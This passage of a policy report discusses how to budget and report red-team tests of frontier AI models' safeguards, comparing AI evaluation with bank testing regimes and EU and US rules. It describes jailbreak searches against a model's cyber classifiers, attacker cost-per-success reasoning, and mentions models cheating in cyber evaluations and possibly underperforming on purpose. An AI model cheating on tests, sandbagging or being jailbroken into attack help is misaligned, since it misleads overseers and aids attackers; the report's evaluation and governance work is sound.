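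The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling added four points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would add about 17. Large gains therefore get expensive, but the average attempt at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost only around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Even an attacker at RAND's lowest level, with $1,000, could pay for about 100 average attempts.

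AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how the token budget affects the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. For the best models on narrow cyber tasks, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If a developer's danger threshold were an eight-hour task, these models would fall well below it when tested with the smaller budget and well above it with the larger one.

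When the token budget is small, agents fail the hardest tasks first, because long tasks need more tokens. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator can use this relationship to set a first budget from the length of the attack in the threat model, though individual tasks vary a lot and AISI has tested it only in hacking and software engineering.

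Newer models also make better use of large token budgets, so a limit that was high enough last year may now be too low. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours when its budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Comparing models at a single low budget can therefore understate both the newest model's ability and how quickly ability is growing.

More computing doesn't always improve results. On a set of healthcare questions, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. A would-be poisoner often gets no such feedback until they reach a laboratory. For biological tests, a developer may learn more by paying for expert time than for extra tokens.

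METR (2026) suggests that on most current tasks, an AI agent's results level off sooner than a person's as spending rises. If so, a group with little money will get the most from AI, while a richer one will do better by combining AI with skilled people. A test that spends its whole budget on longer AI runs may underestimate the richer group.

Irregular proposes using cost per success to set the budget for each attempt. The evaluator divides the cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. Suppose 100 short attempts cost $1,000 and succeed five times, or $200 per success. Making the attempts longer raises the total cost to $1,800 and the number of successes to 12, or $150 each. Making them longer still raises the total to $2,600 but yields only 13 successes, or $200 each. The middle budget has the lowest cost per success, so a criminal who attacks hundreds of similar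 victims would probably choose it.

This measure suits a criminal who doesn't care which victim they get. A spy who needs to break into one particular ministry would pay for the longest attempts if they added any chance of success. For that attacker, the evaluator should keep raising the budget until results stop improving or the budget reaches the most the spy could spend.

### Tools, prompting and retraining

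Besides computing time, an attacker can give a model better tools, such as a place to run code or a program that summarises earlier work when a long conversation no longer fits in the model's memory. Other software lets an agent try again after a failed attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), models had 5 to 30 million tokens per run and could submit up to 999 answers, though another model stopped the run if at least three submissions in a row were essentially the same. Allowing this many attempts is realistic for an attacker who can test a forged password file on their own computer, but too generous for one whose target locks the account after five wrong guesses.

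Expert prompting takes human time. In its best-practice guidance for automated evaluations, NAAIMES (2026) includes elicitation experiments in the design stage, before evaluators write the final code and run the test. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains how to run these experiments. A sensible approach is to let experts improve their prompts on practice tasks, then measure the model on different ones. Otherwise, the experts may just find prompts that suit the test.

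Retraining is the most demanding method, and it is realistic only if the attacker can download or steal the model's weights or use a service for customising it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an early study of this kind, in which OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking before releasing its weights. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that had not reached the company's "High" risk threshold in either field.

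That finding is now only of historical interest because models have improved so much, but the study's design is still useful. OpenAI asked what a well-equipped attacker could turn the model into, not just what the released version would do. Few attackers had OpenAI's staff, data and computers, so the study probably overestimated what most of them could achieve at the time. It could not establish a permanent upper limit, because anyone with the weights can try again years later with better methods.

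Evaluators can also overestimate a model when it cheats. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. For example, a model that finds the answer in a misplaced file has not shown that it can break into a network. Long runs give a model more opportunities to cheat, so evaluators need to inspect surprising successes as well as surprising failures.

### What the EU Code requires

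Appendix 3.2 of the Code's safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) requires developers to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the relevant risk scenario. They must also match the tools and software they expect people to use with the model.

The budget depends directly on the threat model. If a developer's scenario involves a gang that can run agents for 50 million tokens per task, an evaluation with 2.5 million tokens would fall short of what the gang could do. Even if the attacker in the scenario is weak, the developer also has to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods that reduce the risk of underestimating the model, including the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.

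The duty is less specific for safeguards. Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test safeguards under adversarial pressure, and the breadth and depth of the tests depend on how much the developer relies on those safeguards. It doesn't repeat the requirement to match misuse actors.

Appendix 3.4 of the Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, and calls for enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Twenty business days gives one full-time evaluator 160 hours and ten evaluators 1,600, less than a third of the 5,200 hours available to the Code's ten professionals. The comparison is imperfect because the professionals appear in the Code's rules on theft, and evaluators don't have to break into anything if the developer gives them a version of the model without safeguards.

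The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, also requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, in case evaluations failed to draw out the model's full ability. Their reports to the EU's AI Office must explain how they elicited the model and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples could help the AI Office spot runs that ended early or failed because of a software bug.

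There is little public evidence on compliance, and it is already old. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, compared what eight developers had published about elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their methods. Google DeepMind, for example, reported 10 to 50 parallel attempts in its cyber evaluations. OpenAI listed retraining, software and prompting but didn't specify which evaluations used which methods. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

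This evidence covers only what the companies disclosed. A developer may do careful work without publishing it, and the Code binds only those that sign it. Even the three companies with better disclosure mostly described their methods without comparing them with a particular attacker's. Google DeepMind, for example, disclosed that it had tried up to 50 times, but not whether the attacker it had in mind would have tried more.

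### Budget, safety margin and stopping rule

A developer can now set the effort for a test against the extortion gang of ten. The figures below are an example, and another developer could reasonably choose different ones.

1. Convert the attacker's resources into hours, attempts and computing money. The gang has 5,200 hours, and the developer assumes that half of them, 2,600, would go on the model. It also assumes 5,000 attempts, from 100 accounts with 50 attempts each, and €200,000 for computing.
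2. Subtract what the testers receive for free. Suppose the developer shares documents about its classifiers and estimates that the gang would need 600 hours to learn the same things. The testers then need 2,000 hours.
3. Spend about a tenth of the budget on a pilot. Run the same tasks with several computing budgets, and try more than one set of tools. If results are still improving at the largest budget, increase it. If they have levelled off, move the money to human testers or a different method.
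4. Add a safety margin. Testers may be less skilled than the gang, and the gang's tools will improve while the model is on the market. A margin of 50% brings the total to 3,000 hours, which ten people could complete in seven and a half weeks.
5. Write down when the test will stop before it begins. Otherwise a manager who wants to launch the model could end the test as soon as the results look good.

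At €192 an hour, the testers would cost €576,000. Including computing, the total is under €800,000, less than the gang's own budget. A developer that can't afford this can still run a smaller test, but it should describe the result as evidence about an attacker with fewer resources.

The 50% margin is a judgement, and it may be far too small. When AISI raised the token budget twentyfold, the best models' time horizon grew sevenfold, so 50% more effort might lengthen it only a little. Where extra testing is too expensive, the developer can instead build the margin into its threshold for acting. For example, it could strengthen its safeguards once a model completes six-hour attacks, even if it thinks serious danger begins at 14 hours.

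Capability evaluations can sometimes stop early without losing much. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes software that ends repeated trials once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tested the software in nine settings with 200 tasks and ten repeats of each. The software saved 57% to 97% of the planned trials and led to the same overall conclusions. The evaluator can then use the savings for longer runs of the hardest tasks.

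That approach is risky when successes are rare. A long series of failures makes the estimated success rate look precise and stable, even though the next attempt might succeed. AISI's software therefore requires more data when the estimated rate is below 1%. Jailbreak searches require even more caution, because testers may be about to find something that greatly changes their chances of success.

In a safeguard test, the testers should continue until they have used the full budget or achieved the complete goal, even if they are getting no results. If they are making clear progress when the budget runs out, as AISI was with Fable 5, the developer should extend the test or assume that the attacker would have succeeded.

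After a repair, only attempts against the repaired system count toward the upper bound on p. Suppose testers break the safeguards on attempt 150 of 200, the developer fixes the weakness, and the last 50 attempts fail. The upper bound is then about 6%, not the 1.5% that 200 failed attempts would give. The developer should therefore keep a substantial part of the budget for testing after its final repair, and restart the count if it changes the safeguards again.

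## Reporting the result and deciding whether the test was enough

When the testers have used up their budget, the developer has to write a short summary of what happened. Customers, journalists and governments will rely on it, usually without seeing the test. A bounded claim works well here because it states both the result and the conditions under which it holds.

### Writing a bounded claim

For a red team test, a bounded claim should state:

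- which attacker from the threat model the testers imitated
- how many testers took part, and what they were good at
- how many hours, attempts and computing resources they used
- what access they started with, and any leg-ups
- which version of the model and its safeguards they attacked
- what they achieved, and what they tried without success
- what they did not try, and why

DORA already requires banks' testers to report much of this. Under the European Commission's regulation, they must report within four weeks of the end of the attack, listing the flags they reached and missed, the routes and techniques that worked and failed, any leg-ups, and every departure from the plan. Without the failed routes, a reader could misjudge the bank. If the testers mention only that they got in through the help desk, nobody can tell whether they also tried a supplier's account and found it secure.

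AI developers' claims are often much looser. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 says the model's cyber classifiers should withstand several days of continuous attack by "top red team experts". Using what Anthropic has published about the tests, a bounded version might read:

> A team of [number] from Trajectory Labs spent about ten days attacking the launch version of the cyber safeguards. In five of those days, it adapted an approach from an earlier version and exploited a flaw in Firefox. It spent the other five looking for a universal jailbreak with a method AISI had already announced, and found none. AISI's experts got answers to individual hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. They were still trying to make a long attack reliable when the model was released. An ordinary customer who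 behaved like these testers would have lost their account after about [time].

The square brackets mark facts that Anthropic's published accounts omit. The new version is less flattering, but the original wasn't necessarily false. Whether the classifiers "withstood" AISI depends on whether several steps of an attack count as a success, and a bounded claim lets readers judge that.

A developer with room for only one sentence could write, "In tests lasting from about two to ten days, expert teams got the model to help with parts of a cyberattack, but none reported a long attack that worked reliably." This is nearly as short as the original and much harder to misread.

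Such detail might help criminals, since a list of untested routes could suggest where to attack. The financial schemes deal with this by separating the facts about the test from the technical evidence. The Bank of England tells banks to remove server names, configuration details and personal information from the reports they give the regulator. The number of testers and the time they spent would be of little use to a criminal, so an AI developer could similarly publish these facts, along with the access the testers had, and give the details of jailbreaks and untested routes only to a government body.

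### Was the test enough?

The developer can compare the claim with each attacker in its threat model. The testers may have succeeded, failed despite having that attacker's resources, or failed with fewer resources. The last outcome is easy to mistake for evidence that the attacker would fail too.

The 3,000-hour test against the extortion gang was based on the 2,600 hours in the threat model, minus 600 for the documents the testers received, plus a 50% margin. If several testers leave early and the team finds nothing in 1,800 hours, the developer can reverse the calculation. Removing the margin leaves 1,200 hours, and adding back the 600 gives 1,800 hours of attacker effort, about 70% of the threat model's figure. The developer can then extend the test or report that it covered a gang working 1,800 hours.

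In CBEST, the bank, the regulator and both providers must check at a review workshop that the test covered the agreed scope. The Bank of England says the parties should consider extending the test if the testers have not carried out every scenario in full. The testers also remind the bank of threats that the test left out.

A CBEST test closes with an opinion on what more time and resources would have achieved. AI testers could turn this into a forecast, with each tester privately writing down the chance that another month's work would reach the goal. The developer could then pay some teams to work the extra month and compare the results with the forecasts. If testers who gave themselves a 10% chance succeeded half the time, readers should distrust the next forecast that more work would probably fail.

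CBEST has no pass mark, which gives a bank less reason to hide its weaknesses. But a bank is already open for business when it is tested, so the regulator can agree a repair plan and let the bank keep operating. A developer with a new model has to decide whether to release it, and will want a result that permits the launch.

The best remedy is to separate describing the result from deciding what to do about it. The testers would write the bounded claim, and people who don't work on the launch would apply a rule that the developer wrote down beforehand. The rule could include options between release and refusal, such as releasing the model only to vetted users while testing continues if the test falls short.

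### How financial regulators discourage manipulation

A bank could get a good result by choosing an easy test. This is one reason CBEST providers must report a bank that hides weak systems, warns its defenders or presses for a favourable report. The Bank of England also requires providers to report altered final reports. It tells banks to notify CREST if a provider manipulates the process, and CREST then investigates.

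A provider that reports its client may lose future business, so the duty to report is probably weak by itself. CBEST also gives the regulator other ways to notice a problem. The bank's contracts must let the regulator obtain every draft and final document on request, so the regulator can check whether a serious finding was removed between drafts. The bank also can't vet the testers' assessment of its defenders before the regulator receives it.

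DORA relies more on approval in advance. During the attack, the European Commission's regulation also requires the testers to report to the authority's test managers at least weekly, and the bank needs the managers' approval to change the plan. The bank, the testers, the intelligence provider and the test managers must all agree to end the attack phase, so the bank can't end it alone if it's worried about what the testers might find next.

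The authority then issues the attestation, which gives the dates of the test, the functions it covered, the length of the attack in days, whether the bank used internal testers, and the documents the authority examined. It isn't required to include which attackers the testers simulated or whether they reached their flags. The attestation is good evidence that a bank underwent a proper test, but not that the bank did well.

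One item in the attestation refers to a paragraph that doesn't exist in the final regulation. The item was apparently meant to disclose whether the bank had used the exception for providers who lack the normal qualifications, which a reader would want to know.

AI developers could adopt the anti-manipulation duties without waiting for a law. A contract could entitle testers to contact a named government body if the developer narrows the scope, warns its abuse investigators, marks the testers' accounts as friendly or asks for a softer conclusion. It could also require that the same body receive every draft of the report. These terms would add little expense, and a developer that refused them would have to explain why.

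Publishing lessons for the whole industry is harder in AI than in banking. The Bank of England's anonymised findings for 2025 cover 13 assessments in a sector with many more firms than that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. With so few labs, readers could often guess which one a finding concerned, so developers would have to share detailed lessons privately before anyone published a summary.

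### Who decides in AI

Governments increasingly expect developers to write down how they manage severe risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. Publishing a framework lets others see the developer's choices, but the developer usually still makes them, including which attacker to test against.

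The EU's Code of Practice goes somewhat further by specifying the attackers for theft and setting expectations for the time and elicitation evaluations need. But for misuse, the developer writes the scenarios that determine who the attackers are, and no authority has to approve them before testing starts.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, has stronger powers. Under Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In its own evaluation, the Commission could choose the attacker, the scope and the effort. These powers are mainly for cases where a developer's information is inadequate or a serious risk needs investigation, so they are closer to an inspection than to DORA's routine approval of every test.

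Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that a US executive order of 2 June 2026 told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to design a framework for developers to ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for special treatment. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order explicitly does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

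The government therefore sets one measure of what a model can do. It is unclear whether it also specifies which attacker safeguard tests should simulate, because the framework is private. The administration reportedly finalised it in early August and has not released it since, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Keeping the benchmark secret makes some sense, since developers then can't train their models to pass it. But also keeping the rules secret prevents outsiders from judging what attacks an approved model has withstood.

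Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says that a jailbreak report from Amazon apparently prompted the export controls on Fable 5, and criticises the government for acting without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds. It adds that outsiders could hardly tell whether the government was motivated by safety or dislike of Anthropic. If the government had named an attacker and a threshold beforehand, it could have checked whether the jailbreak put that attacker past the threshold.

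The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes licensing, warns that any regulatory choke point will become a tool of political power. It prefers voluntary sharing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release since 2024. Its worry about political power is reasonable, but the Fable 5 case suggests that governments can block a model even without a licensing law. Publishing test conditions would make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike.

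The newest voluntary promises also leave the terms of testing open. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors, form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. The listed commitments do not specify an attacker, a scope or a number of hours, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor could do excellent work under these terms, but could also meet them by checking only that a developer had followed its own procedures.

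Three bills in Congress would go further. As they stood on 4 December, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Bill | Who would test or verify | Standard for release | Could anyone but the developer set the attacker, scope or effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Indirectly, if a verifier rejects the developer's approach |
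| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release | Probably, if approval depends on the verifiers' tests |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards | Yes for scope and effort, and for the attacker if the standards name one |

The answers in the last column are inferences from who would hold power under each bill. Neither Hashim and colleagues' comparison nor the sponsors' statement on the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions a specific attacker to test against.

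The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the FRONTIER Act, describes the bill as it stood before its latest revision. Verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's framework is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk, and a separate auditor would certify that the company follows it. Much therefore depends on what verifiers examine. A strict verifier could reject a framework that tests only against hobbyists, but if a lenient one accepted it, the developer could pass the audit without testing against more capable attackers.

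An earlier draft may have been stricter. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, compares the draft's verification to an independent "crash test", with CAISI rather than the company setting the acceptable level of risk. The comparison is apt because a crash test would be of little use if each carmaker chose the speed, and the attacker and effort in a red team test are equivalent to that speed.

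The SAFE AI Act would give outsiders the most control, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Lawmakers could use that time to add a short requirement that the regulator approve the threat model and test plan, as authorities do under DORA.

### How far the comparison with banks carries

Developers can make a strong case that bank-style testing is too slow. Under the European Commission's regulation, a bank has up to six months after notification to submit its scope and up to eight weeks at the end to summarise the findings. Including the intelligence work, attack and replay in between, a bank that used all this time would need about 60 weeks, plus time for the authority's own reviews. Anthropic followed Fable 5 with versions 5.1 and 5.2 within six months, so a 60-week test would mostly describe a model that customers had stopped using.

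Delay can also make people less safe. A new release may have better safeguards than the one it replaces, and attackers can switch to other developers' models during the test. Testers are scarce, so a long test of one model may leave others untested. Fable 5's most serious known jailbreak emerged during public use, and Anthropic blocked it within three weeks. A developer could reasonably argue that money spent on faster detection and repair would protect more people than another month of testing.

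Governments may not keep up either. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that requiring assessment before release would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to match the pace of releases. It also suggests that, because there are so few frontier labs, assessment by the government could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry.

These are good reasons not to repeat a full bank-style test for every release. Financial regulators don't test every bank this way, and AI developers could be equally selective about releases. A deep test makes sense when a model crosses a new danger threshold, when the developer redesigns the model's safeguards, or before the developer publishes the weights, because it can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Other releases could get a short test focused on what has changed.

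Suppose a developer releases six models a year. Testing each for 3,000 hours would take 18,000 hours and, at €192 an hour, cost about €3.5 million. One 3,000-hour test and five 120-hour tests would take 3,600 hours and cost about €690,000. This would save 80%, but it depends on the safeguards staying similar from one release to the next. Short tests should therefore check each layer separately, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

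The developer could also prepare much of a deep test in advance. A profile of an extortion gang is still useful when a new model comes out. DORA lets authorities supply a general description of the threats to a whole sector, and if a government body kept a similar description for AI up to date, developers would need to add only the details specific to their own models. They could also keep a team under contract all year so hiring didn't delay a release.

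Outside scrutiny is also more useful for AI developers because they are more likely than banks to have the same weaknesses as their competitors. A badly configured server at one bank usually doesn't help anyone attack another, unless the two share a supplier, but a jailbreak for one model may work on several companies' models. A developer that finds one therefore has information its competitors urgently need, and CBEST's periodic reports would be too slow to pass it on. Developers would need a confidential channel that works within days, run by a neutral body, because a company may hesitate to tell its rivals how to break its product.

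A bank also needs a licence to operate, which gives its supervisor strong leverage over it. Most AI developers need no comparable licence, so an authority that objected to a voluntary test plan might be unable to change it. The MONITOR Act would give an authority that power by requiring approval before release. Until such a law exists, much of the pressure on developers has to come from customers and governments, which can refuse to rely on a result that doesn't state who attacked the model, for how long and with what access.
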